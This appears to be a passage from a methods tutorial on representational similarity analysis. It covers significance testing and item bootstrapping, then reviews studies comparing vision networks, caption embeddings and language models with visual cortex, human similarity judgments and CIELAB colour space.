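A permutation test needs more items when the reference structure is a category scheme, because swapping two items in the same category, such as two animals, leaves the scheme unchanged. Four items in two pairs have only three distinct arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/3. Twenty items in two groups of ten have 92,378 arrangements, which is more than enough.

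A significant result shows only that the two matrices are related. In Nili and colleagues' simulation, all but one of the candidates were significantly related to the simulated brain data when tested across participants, even though several had very small correlations. Schütt and colleagues explain that nearly identical pictures tend to be close together in nearly any representation of images. The matrices of even very different systems therefore tend to correlate positively, so a significant tau gives little support to any one model.

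The permutation test also can't show which of two layers matches people better. Shuffling the labels simulates the null hypothesis that the matrices are unrelated. To compare two layers, the null hypothesis must instead be that both are equally, and perhaps strongly, related to the reference.

### The bootstrap over items

To compare two models, the analyst needs to know how much the difference between their scores would vary with a different set of items. The bootstrap estimates this by treating the study's items as a stand-in for all the items the analyst could have used.

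With 40 items, the analyst draws 40 at random with replacement, so some items appear more than once and, on average, a little over a third don't appear at all. The analyst then builds the reference matrix and both models' matrices for the drawn items, and removes entries that pair an item with its own copy, because they are 0 in every matrix and would raise every score. The analyst then computes the difference between the two models' scores.

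After a thousand or more such draws, the standard deviation of the differences estimates the uncertainty in the original difference. Dividing the original difference by this standard deviation gives a t statistic for a standard t-test.

Schütt and colleagues checked the method on simulated experiments, where they could repeat the whole study with new items and measure the true variation. The bootstrap over items was accurate with about 40 or more items. With fewer, it overestimated the uncertainty, so researchers who use few items may miss real differences but are less likely to report false ones.

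They also tested what happens when researchers ignore the choice of items. They created pairs of models that made different predictions but matched the truth equally well over a pool of 1,000 items. Each simulated experiment used a random selection from the pool, on which one model fit slightly better by luck. A sound test at the 5% level should give a false positive in at most 5% of these experiments.

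Tests that considered only the variation between participants gave false positives in up to 60% of simulated experiments. The rate rose with the number of participants and peaked at 40, the largest number tested. More participants give a more precise estimate of which model fits better on the selected items, but they don't make those items more representative. Adding participants therefore makes the test more likely to report a difference that would disappear with other items. Tests that bootstrapped the items stayed below 5% in this simulation, and Schütt and colleagues report false-positive rates below 1% for such tests across their simulations. However, these tests are also less likely to detect real differences.

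### What this means for a fixed network

For a fixed network, the items are often the main source of uncertainty. A trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same input, so running it again adds no information. The reference may also involve no participants, for instance if it is a table of colour coordinates. If a study compares 12 layers on 30 words and reports that layer 8 matches best, the main question is whether layer 8 would also match best on 30 other words. Ratings from 500 people would make the human matrix very precise, but they would not show whether the result holds for other words.

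Bootstrapping the items treats them as a random sample from a larger population. If a researcher has picked only clear cases, such as typical animals and typical vehicles, the result applies to similar clear cases. Sometimes there is no larger population, as in Schütt and colleagues' example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers. A claim about a type of network, rather than one trained copy, also requires several copies trained from different random starting weights. These copies then serve as the participants.

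If both participants and items vary, resampling the two together seems the obvious solution, but it counts the measurement noise three times. Resampling participants alone already includes the noise once, and so does resampling items alone. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstrap variances:

corrected variance ≈ 2 × (participants only + items only) − both together

The noise is then counted 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 time, as are the variation from participants and the variation from items. The exact version includes small adjustments for the number of participants and items.

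### Which comparators separate models best

A comparator should also make it easy to tell better models from worse ones. Schütt and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They fed it random photographs and simulated fMRI data from one layer's activations, averaging nearby units to form each voxel and adding realistic noise. The candidate models were the network's 12 processing steps. For each comparator, they divided the variance between the models' average scores by the variance of a model's score across repeated experiments. A higher ratio means the models are easier to tell apart.

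With 10 simulated participants and 40 pictures, the rank correlations performed about equally well, and they matched or outperformed Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. Discarding the magnitudes of the dissimilarities therefore did little harm here. The simulation doesn't test the problem of ties, because the layers of a network predict almost none.

The study design mattered more than the choice among these comparators. In the main AlexNet simulations, doubling the number of items multiplied the ratio by about 1.9, compared with 1.6 for doubling the number of participants. Doubling the repeated measurements of each item tripled the ratio, partly because the distance measure in these simulations required separate measurements. These numbers depend on how much the simulated participants and pictures differed, and in general it helps most to add more of whatever varies most.

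Whitened versions of Pearson and cosine did better than the rank correlations, and whitened cosine did best. Whitening corrects for the dependence between entries. If d and m are the lists of dissimilarities from the data and the model, and V is the matrix of variances and covariances between entries, the whitened cosine is

dᵀV⁻¹m / √(dᵀV⁻¹d · mᵀV⁻¹m)

Whitened cosine similarity would equal ordinary cosine similarity if the entries of the dissimilarity matrix were independent and equally noisy. In practice, some patterns of change in the matrix are much noisier than others. With n items, the pattern in which all distances grow together has n times the variance of most other patterns. Patterns in which some items move away from everything else while others move closer have n/2 times the variance. Pearson correlation removes the first kind of noise by subtracting the mean but leaves the second,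 whereas whitening gives both less weight.

Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated three published fMRI experiments, two on finger movements and one on 92 pictures. The ordinary comparators chose the correct model clearly less often than the best possible method for such data, while the whitened comparators came close to that method. In earlier simulations, the group found that ignoring the dependence reduced correct choices by 3–12%. The benefit of whitening increased with the number of items. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, Schütt and colleagues found that whitening helped on average but made some areas harder to identify.

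Whitened cosine scores are often close to 1 even for poor models, so Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing every model with a baseline in which all items are equally far apart. The usual V assumes that noise enters through each item's activity pattern. If people rate every pair separately, a careless answer about cat and dog need not affect the answer about cat and car, so the same correction may not suit these ratings.

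### Current recommendations

The most recent advice from this group of researchers is in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025). The advice is to base the choice of distance and comparator on what the models predict and how noisy the measurements are.

They recommend rho-a for models that predict only the order of the dissimilarities, and a whitened comparator for models that predict the relative sizes, including which items should be at distance zero.

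The choice of distance depends on whether the noise is equal and independent across items. Noise makes measured distances too large on average. If every item has the same amount of independent noise, all squared distances grow by the same amount and their expected order doesn't change. Otherwise, even the order can be wrong. Diedrichsen and colleagues showed this with four items that had no true differences but whose noise correlated slightly (at 0.15) between neighbours in the sequence. In a Pearson comparison, a scheme that grouped neighbours and one that grouped alternate items should each have fit better half the time, but the neighbour scheme fit better about 77% of the time.

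Cross-validated distances remove this bias by combining differences from separate measurements of the same items, so that the noise cancels on average. In the four-item simulation, they brought the choice back to 50%. But they require repeated measurements. If the noise is uneven and there are no repeats, van den Bosch and colleagues advise using a different experimental design.

For significance tests, they recommend t-tests that use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty, resampling items whenever the conclusion should extend to new ones. They also ask researchers to state whether a result should hold for new participants, new items or both.

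A network that gives identical activations on every run has no measurement noise, so the main decision is how much to assume about the sizes of the dissimilarities. We rarely have reason to expect cosine distances in a layer to be proportional to people's ratings, which makes rho-a the natural choice under these recommendations.

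## Images: vision networks compared with visual cortex and human judgments

An early large comparison of vision models with the brain used both tau-a and a noise ceiling. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, scored 37 model representations against inferior temporal cortex (IT). The images were 96 colour pictures of isolated objects, half animate (human and animal faces and bodies) and half inanimate (natural and artificial objects). The human data came from fMRI scans of four people, and the monkey data came from cell recordings in two monkeys that had seen 92 of the images.

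The study tested whether IT arranges objects only by how they look or also by what they are. In both species, IT groups human faces with the faces of very different animals and separates animate from inanimate objects. If a model built without category information produced the same clusters, visual similarity could explain them.

### How the models scored

Twenty-seven of the models were older designs. Some computed simple image features, such as colour histograms or silhouettes, and others imitated stages of the visual system. Most used no category labels, and two learned from only 884 labelled images. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte combined all 27 into one representation. They compared the individual models and the combined representation with the eight layers of AlexNet, which had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and with a modified version of AlexNet. All the matrices held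 correlation distances, and the scores below are tau-a.

| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single older model | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| All 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet, layer 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 (output) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, modified to fit human IT | 0.38 | 0.40 |

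The noise ceiling for human IT ran from 0.26 to 0.48, and layer 7 came close to it but did not reach it. Two monkeys were too few to estimate a ceiling for monkey IT. Layer 7 scored significantly higher than the 27 combined models in the human data when the researchers bootstrapped the images, but the difference was not significant in the monkey data.

In early visual cortex, by contrast, the score was highest at layer 2 (0.17) and fell to 0.06 by layer 7. The slight correlation between nearly any two representations of images would not explain why early layers fit an early visual area best and late layers fit a late one.

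The older models differed from IT mainly in lacking its categories. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte measured the share of variance in each matrix that ten category divisions could explain. After they added noise to the models to match the brain data, the share was 0.4 for human IT and below 0.16 for every older model. Layer 7 had categories, but it separated human from animal faces more strongly than IT does, and animate from inanimate objects less strongly.

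Representations that matched human IT better also made it easier for a linear classifier to tell animate from inanimate images (Pearson correlation 0.75). The correlation fell to 0.45 when the IT score used only distances within each of the two groups, so IT's animate and inanimate clusters may not fully explain the relationship.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of supervised training (training with category labels), to which the study's title attributes the result, because AlexNet also differed from the older models in depth and in the number of training images. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* gives a reason to doubt that labels are essential. Across 162 vision models, it finds dimensions that recur regardless of architecture, training objective and dataset. Models with more of these shared dimensions better predicted activity in monkey IT (r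 = 0.74). That study used fitted regressions rather than RSA.

### What reweighting adds

A layer can contain the right features in the wrong proportions. Suppose one unit places the cat, dog, car and truck at 0, 1, 4 and 6. Its squared distances put the six pairs in the same order as the reference line from the running example, so tau is 1. A second unit responds to brightness and is 0 for the cat and car and 5 for the dog and truck. It adds 25 to the squared distance of every pair that differs in brightness, and tau drops to 0.20. Multiplying this added distance by 0.1, so that it is 2.5 instead of 25, brings tau back to 1.

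In general, the reweighted squared distance between items i and j is

d²(i, j) = Σ wₖ dₖ²(i, j), with every wₖ ≥ 0

where dₖ is the distance in the k-th group of features. The formula is linear in the weights, so an analyst can find them with an ordinary least-squares fit that excludes negative values.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used 11 weights, one for each of AlexNet's eight layers and one for each of three new features. They created these features by training linear probes on layer 7's activations for the 884 labelled images, which did not overlap with the 96 test images. The probes distinguished animate from inanimate objects, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. The animate-inanimate probe gives only one number per image, but its output alone scored 0.25 against human IT, slightly more than all of layer 7.

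The score of 0.38 therefore comes from both the category features and the weights fitted to human IT. Fitting doesn't always improve the score. When the researchers used the same procedure to fit 31 weights for the older models, the score against human IT was 0.13, lower than the 0.17 with equal weights.

### Why the fit needs held-out images

Weights can fit the peculiarities of the images or the noise in the brain data, which would inflate the score. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte guarded against this by cross-validation:

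1. Set aside eight images, four animate and four inanimate.
2. Fit the weights to the 3,828 dissimilarities among the other 88 images.
3. Use those weights to predict the 28 dissimilarities among the eight held-out images.
4. Repeat with other selections until every one of the 4,560 dissimilarities has a prediction.

The procedure holds out whole images because dissimilarities that share an image also share its noise, so holding out single pairs would leak information.

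The researchers fitted the weights to human IT only, but the weighted model scored 0.40 against monkey IT, so the weights did not merely capture noise in four people's scans. The held-out images came from the same categories as the rest, so the test shows only that the weights work for new faces, bodies and objects of this kind. They may not work for other images, such as landscapes.

### A different question after fitting

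RSA without fitted weights tests whether the network and the brain region have the same geometry, while RSA with fitted weights tests whether rescaling the network's features can produce the brain region's geometry. A network can fail the first test and pass the second, as AlexNet did here with the category features added.

There is a good case for allowing the stretching. In *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, Kaniuth and Hebart (2021) point out that ordinary RSA weights every unit equally, though some units may carry far more of the relevant information than others. Copying a unit a hundred times would give its feature more influence on the distances without adding any information. The number of network units that represent a feature may have little to do with how strongly the brain expresses it.

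Kaniuth and Hebart gave each unit its own weight in the similarity calculation. If x and y are the activation vectors of two images, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 across p units, their Pearson correlation is Σxᵢyᵢ/p. The reweighted similarity is Σβᵢxᵢyᵢ/p, where the weights βᵢ are fitted to the brain or behavioural data. A late AlexNet layer has 4,096 units, while 92 images give only 4,186 pairs, so they penalised large weights and cross-validated the fit. Reweighting improved the match with fMRI data and people's similarity judgments, and changed which of three networks matched best.

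The argument against flexible fitting is that it lets more networks succeed, which makes success less informative. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* takes fitting further by training entire networks only on fMRI responses. These networks predicted responses to new images about as well as leading networks trained on visual tasks. Accurate prediction after fitting is therefore weak evidence about which kind of training makes a network resemble the brain.

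Kaniuth and Hebart found that reweighted scores can exceed the usual noise ceiling and proposed a new way to compute the ceiling. The usual upper bound assumes one matrix for all participants, but fitting weights to each person separately produces a different matrix for each. A study that reweights should therefore also report the score before fitting.

### Odd-one-out judgments as a reference

People's judgments of similarity can replace the brain data. One way to collect them is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. Unlike a rating scale, the task doesn't require people to agree on what a "5" means.

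To turn choices into a similarity matrix, the analyst can compute how often people left each pair together in the triplets that contain it. The four items in the running example form four triplets. A person who follows the reference line always leaves cat and dog together, or car and truck together, so these pairs get a similarity of 1 and the other four get 0. The result is the two-category matrix, with all its ties. Adding the robot dog at 2.5 produces a finer scale. Cat and robot dog stay together when the third item is the car or the truck but not when it is the dog, so their similarity is 2/3.

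Large sets of items leave most triplets untested. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects, but those objects form over a billion triplets. Each pair occurs in only about eight of the collected choices on average. Analysts therefore fit a vector to each object so that the vectors predict the choices. If S is the similarity of two vectors, such as their dot product, the probability of leaving i and j together is

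exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

The fitted vectors then give a similarity for every pair, including pairs that few people judged.

Analysts can also test a network against the human choices directly, without building a matrix. For each triplet, they find the two images with the most similar activation vectors and treat the third as the network's odd one out. The score is the percentage of triplets where this matches the human choice, and guessing would give 33%. Unlike tau, this score compares only distances that share an item, so it is less sensitive to differences in scale between parts of the space.

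In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give an example where vision models and people disagree. When asked to pick the odd one out from images of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because background colour and texture affect their representations more.

### Levels: coarse and fine distinctions

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested whether such mismatches depend on how broad the distinction is. They collected the Levels dataset, which has three kinds of triplet. Coarse-grained triplets show images from three categories, fine-grained triplets three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets two images from one category and one from another.

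Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited 508 people online and kept the data of 473. Most of those excluded had failed attention checks or often responded too late. Five people judged each triplet. The images came from ImageNet, a standard collection with many dog breeds and bird species, so the researchers sampled from 717 broader classes to keep dogs and birds from dominating.

The table gives the range of scores for seven vision networks, before and after training on human-like judgments. Human agreement is how often one person's choice matched the majority of the other four.

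| Triplets | Human agreement | Networks before | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 61.9% | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine-grained | 65.9% | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% |

Before the extra training, the largest network trained on ImageNet's category labels had the highest class-boundary score and the lowest coarse-grained score, barely above guessing. Its training rewarded separating a thousand categories but did little to encourage placing a dog nearer to a fish than to a chair. The best network on coarse-grained triplets, DINOv2, was trained on images without labels. This complicates the 2014 finding that the label-trained network matched IT best, although the two studies used different networks and references.

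The networks were scored against the majority choice, which is less noisy than any one person's choice. A network that always predicted the majority choice would score 100%, so human agreement is not an upper limit here, and a score above it doesn't mean that a network's choices are more humanlike than a person's.

### Training networks towards human judgments

THINGS has too few images to retrain a large network directly. Lampinen and Greff explain that networks quickly overfit to these images and lose earlier skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore worked in three stages.

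They began with SigLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, and left its weights unchanged. They then fitted a linear map x′ = Wx + b from each activation vector x to a new vector x′. This map is far more flexible than the 2014 reweighting because W can mix all 1,152 dimensions of the vectors. A penalty kept W close to a uniform rescaling to preserve the network's fine distinctions. The map raised SigLIP's accuracy on THINGS triplets from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.7%.

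The researchers then used the adapted network as a teacher to label ten million triplets of ImageNet images. They recorded a probability for each possible choice, which preserved some of the uncertainty in human judgments, and called the dataset AligNet. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

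The students could improve just by imitating SigLIP, without any benefit from the human data, so Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a control teacher that had no human-based map. The table shows the results for ViT-B, which had learned from ImageNet labels, and for DINOv2. The last reference comes from an earlier study by Cichy and colleagues, in which people arranged images on a screen by similarity.

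| Network and reference | Original | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, coarse-grained triplets | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2, coarse-grained triplets | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B, fine-grained triplets | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| DINOv2, fine-grained triplets | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| ViT-B, arranged images (Spearman) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
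| DINOv2, arranged images (Spearman) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

For ViT-B, imitating SigLIP accounts for much of the improvement, and for most of it on fine-grained triplets. For DINOv2, nearly all the improvement depends on the human data. The image arrangements are a strong test because other people produced them in a different task. In another set of ratings, the benefit was clear for animals and cars, but the training methods gave similar results for fruits, furniture and vegetables, which the researchers suspect are less common in THINGS.

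The human-based training also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. On coarse-grained triplets, the Spearman correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Distances between the networks' representations also changed in line with the hierarchy of categories. In the original ViT-B, for instance, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after training they were closer to other animals.

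Performance on other tasks improved too. When a classifier had only one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. All the tested networks improved on benchmarks where the test images come from different subgroups than the training images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These before-and-after comparisons alone don't separate the effect of human judgments from the effect of learning from a strong teacher.

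The scores after training show that a network can learn a human-like arrangement and apply it to new images. Only the original scores are evidence about whether ordinary vision training produces that arrangement by itself. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that similarity judgments depend on context and may vary between individuals and cultures, so a perfect match may not always be desirable.

### Captions and visual cortex

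Language models trained only on text can match responses in high-level visual cortex if they receive captions of the images. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) studied this finding in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*. The finding challenges one explanation for the 2014 results, that networks and brains develop similar representations because both have to recognise objects.

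The researchers used fMRI data from eight people who had viewed the same 906 photographs without captions. For each photograph, they took one caption written by a crowdworker and generated five more with different vision-language models. Five text-only language models then turned every caption into a vector. The researchers computed pairwise cosine distances among the caption vectors and among the brain responses, and compared the resulting matrices with Spearman's correlation. They did this separately for brain areas that respond strongly to faces, to bodies and to places.

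The best caption vectors matched the brain's geometry about as well as vision network features. Both fell well short of the noise ceiling, each explaining less than half of the explainable variance, and the shortfall was largest in place areas. With the human captions, the best language model's estimated correlation was 0.20 in body areas, 0.12 in face areas and 0.14 in place areas. These numbers are not comparable with the 2014 tau-a scores because the comparator, images, brain areas and noise ceilings all differ.

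The way Bavaresco and colleagues selected layers may favour the captions. For each participant, they reported the layer with the highest score. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and they had more layers to choose from in the language models than in ResNet-50, a vision network from which they used only six.

The researchers varied the captions and the language models to find out what makes caption vectors work. The choice of language model had the more consistent effect. Models trained to represent the meaning of whole texts did better than models trained only to predict the next word. More detailed captions helped in face and body areas, but in place areas most machine-generated captions did worse than the human ones when combined with one of the best language models. Meaning therefore seems to matter more than the amount of visual detail.

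Bavaresco and colleagues also used regressions to predict the activity of individual voxels from the caption vectors, and scored the predictions by Pearson correlation on held-out images. Image features scored slightly higher than the caption vectors on this measure. The best layers also differed between methods. In one language model, Qwen3 Embedding, the regressions worked best at layers 26–29, while the geometry matched face and body areas best at layer 24 and place areas at layer 31. Whether a comparison is fitted can therefore change which model and which layer match the brain best.

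The person or vision-language model that wrote each caption had already recognised what was in the picture, so the match doesn't show that a text-only model processes images as the brain does. But it suggests that much of the geometry measured in these areas depends on what a scene contains, which many different systems can represent.

The same participants had also arranged 100 of the photographs by similarity. Some caption vectors matched these arrangements better than any vision network, and the best of these vectors came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

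## Colour: text-trained language models compared with perceptual colour space

Colour is a good test of what a model can learn from text alone, because researchers have measured how people perceive colours and a text-trained model receives no visual input. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains why a match between representations learned from text and those learned through the senses would matter. If a mapping between them preserved every concept and every relation between concepts, any computation on the sensory representations could in principle run on those learned from text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for such a match using Kendall's tau, with the CIELAB colour space as the reference.

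### CIELAB

The International Commission on Illumination published CIELAB in 1976. It gives every colour three coordinates: L* for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The calculation starts from three numbers, X, Y and Z, which describe how strongly a light stimulates standard human vision. Each is divided by its value for white. Except in very dark colours, the coordinates are then

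L* = 116 ∛Y − 16, a* = 500 (∛X − ∛Y), b* = 200 (∛Y − ∛Z)

The cube roots model the eye's greater sensitivity to differences among dark shades. A surface that reflects 18% of the light looks about halfway between black and white, and its L* is about 50. The subtractions model how the visual system contrasts red with green and blue with yellow. As a result, equal distances in CIELAB correspond roughly to equally visible differences, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable under controlled conditions.

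Distance in CIELAB only approximates perceived difference. Plain distance exaggerates the differences between vivid colours, so later formulas, including the CMC formula that Abdou and colleagues used, adjust it. CIELAB also measures small differences more reliably than large ones, such as those between red and green or red and blue.

### From colour chips to tau

Abdou and colleagues built the reference from 330 colour chips that 51 speakers of American English had named in an earlier study. For each colour term, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips given that name. They kept the 18 terms used at least 100 times, including red, green, peach, olive and lavender, which gives 153 pairs.

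The networks were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models from 2018 to 2020. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, and ELECTRA learned to spot replaced ones. The researchers extracted a vector for each term in three ways:

- from the word alone
- from random web sentences containing the word, averaging the vectors
- from controlled sentences that were the same for every colour, such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt". Three sentence frames and 122 objects gave 366 sentences per term.

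The similarity of two terms in a network was the Pearson correlation of their vectors. In the colour space, it was exp(−0.001 d²), where d is the distance between the terms' average colours. This formula reflects the assumption that colours beyond some distance look entirely different. Colours 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, colours 60 apart have 0.03, and colours 100 apart have almost 0.

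However, the formula does not affect tau, because it leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. The score therefore does not depend on the assumption about large differences.

### The scores

The table shows tau for the best layer of each network, with the average over layers in brackets.

| Network | Word alone | Random sentences | Controlled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.16 (0.01) | 0.26 (0.20) | 0.24 (0.19) |
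| RoBERTa | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.19 (0.14) |
| ELECTRA | 0.13 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.19) | 0.23 (0.16) |

With sentences, most layers had a significant correlation with CIELAB. When the researchers shuffled the average colours among the terms, no correlation was significant, so the procedure does not produce agreement by itself. BERT's correlation of 0.26 means that about 63% of comparisons agree.

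The agreement seems to come from broad groups of colours. In both CIELAB and BERT, for example, violet is close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive, black and gray. Within these groups, Abdou and colleagues found no consistent match in the order of similarities.

Two simpler methods scored close to the networks. FastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, scored 0.23. Statistics on which words occur within three words of each colour term scored 0.17. Much of the structure that tau measures can therefore be recovered from simple patterns of word use, without a deep network.

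### Choosing the best layer

The data don't show that BERT represents colour better than fixed word vectors do. Choosing the best of two dozen layers tends to inflate a network's score, as with the caption models in visual cortex, while fastText has only one set of vectors to choose from. With random sentences, BERT's best layer scores two standard deviations above its average layer, about where the highest of 24 random draws would usually fall. The average layer scores 0.20, below fastText.

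RoBERTa's best layer scores 0.33 on isolated words, the highest score in the study, but its layers average 0.02 in that condition, with a standard deviation of 0.11. On sentences, which are closer to its training data, the best layer scores 0.20. Comparing only the maximum scores would lead to the wrong conclusion about which input works best.

A label permutation test can correct for the choice of layer if the analyst scores every layer on each shuffle, keeps only the highest tau, and compares the best layer's real score with those maxima. The analyst can also choose the layer using some terms and score it on the others, but half of 18 terms leaves only 36 pairs. Reporting every layer's score also helps.

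With so few colour terms, differences of a few hundredths in tau between networks mean little. In this study, a tau of 0.14 was not significant, but one of 0.16 was. The results still suggest that larger networks match CIELAB better. Across four smaller versions of BERT, the best layer's tau rose from 0.08 to 0.16 with controlled sentences, though not at every step. Having more layers to choose from could raise the best score in larger networks, but the average over layers also rose, from 0.04 to 0.09, and reached 0.19 in the large version.

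### Why the linear map scored much higher

Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the word vectors to CIELAB coordinates. They measured its selectivity, which is the share of variance it explains in held-out chips minus the share it explains when the chips' colours are shuffled. The best layers reached 0.74–0.78. Selectivity and tau are on different scales, but these values suggest a far stronger match than tau does.

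Both results can be true partly because a linear map can ignore most of a word's vector. About 30 to 40 of the 1,024 dimensions were enough to explain 70% of the variance in colour. The vector also carries information about grammar, frequency and associations, which affects the distances that RSA compares.

The other reason is less favourable to the linear map. Its items were the 330 chips, and each chip's vector was the average of the vectors for the words people had used for it. The test held out some chips, but the same 18 words described both those chips and the ones used to fit the map.

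Random vectors for the 18 words could do well on this test without any colour geometry. A linear map with 1,024 dimensions could still send each word to its own average colour, so a new chip that most people call blue would land near the average blue. Shuffling the chips' colours destroys the link between names and colours, so the control would do badly and selectivity would be high.

The results fit this explanation. Selectivity was between 0.70 and 0.78 for every large network's best layer and every simpler method. Even the isolated words, whose average tau was about 0, reached 0.75 in their best layers. A stricter test would hold out whole colour terms, much as Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte held out whole images.

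### Warm and cool colours

Warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better on average than cool ones such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this to Edward Gibson and colleagues' finding that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones. Gibson's group attributes the difference to what people talk about, since salient objects tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool-coloured. The same bias could affect how people use colour words in text, and so what a network learns from that text.

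To test this, Abdou and colleagues calculated how hard it would be for a listener to identify each chip from its name. The linear map's predictions tended to be worse for chips that were harder to identify, but the Spearman correlations were only 0.12–0.17.

They then looked for features of word use that predict how well a colour term matches CIELAB. Terms that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, while terms that describe many different nouns matched better. Terms that appear more often in sentences stating an object's colour, such as "the banana is yellow", did not match significantly better. These explanations are tentative because the study tested several features on only 18 terms.

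### Asking later models for similarity ratings

Researchers can also ask a large language model how similar pairs of colours are and build the matrix from its answers. This works even for models whose internal activations are not public. But the answers may involve recalled facts or arithmetic, and their geometry could differ from that of the model's layers.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described each stimulus in text, such as the hex code #FF0000 for red, and gave three human ratings as examples. Each model rated every pair ten times. The table shows the highest of the three models' Pearson correlations with human data.

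| Sense | Items | Highest correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The correlation for consonants is less weak than it looks, because two halves of the human data correlated with each other at only 0.63. The human ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

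The three senses with the highest scores are also those in which numbers can specify the stimulus. A model can rank many pairs of tones by similarity using only the distance between their frequencies, since 440 Hz is closer to 466 Hz than to 880 Hz. This distance would not show that tones an octave apart sound especially similar to Western listeners, but the models' ratings did peak at exactly one octave.

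Marjieh and colleagues replaced the hex codes to find out what GPT-4 relied on. With colour names, which rule out arithmetic on the codes, the correlation was 0.79. With images of the colours it was 0.77, and with words people associate with each colour it was 0.53. GPT-4's training data included images, but its advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from text.

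Later studies extend the approach to smell. *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can to some degree infer odour similarity from odour names. *Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions* (2026) uses ratings for all 12,720 pairs of 160 odour names. A related task is to rate how strongly a word's meaning involves each sense. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger GPT models came closer to human ratings than smaller ones, but all of them differed from people more than people differed from one another.

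### Matching colours without their labels

A high correlation can come from broad groups alone, as in the BERT result. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, therefore used a stricter test. RSA takes it as given that red in one matrix corresponds to red in the other. Their method removes the labels and tries to recover the correspondence from the distances alone. It searches for the matching Γ that minimises

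Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where D and D′ are the two dissimilarity matrices, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which item i in one matrix corresponds to item k in the other. The sum is small if matched pairs have similar distances. The search can get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers ran it 500 times with different settings and kept the best result. Only then did they use the labels, to count how many colours had found their own counterpart.

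The running example shows how this differs from a correlation. Its four items can be matched in 24 ways, and two of these matchings fit equally well, the correct one and one that swaps the cat and the dog. The network's distances from the cat to the two vehicles add up to 1.5, as do its distances from the dog to the vehicles. Spearman's rho is 0.77, but without labels the distances can't be used to tell the two animals apart.

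The human data came from 426 people with typical colour vision, who rated pairs from a set of 93 colours on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes. The table compares each matrix of ratings with the one from people with typical vision. By chance, 1.1% of colours would match.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Spearman | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
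| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
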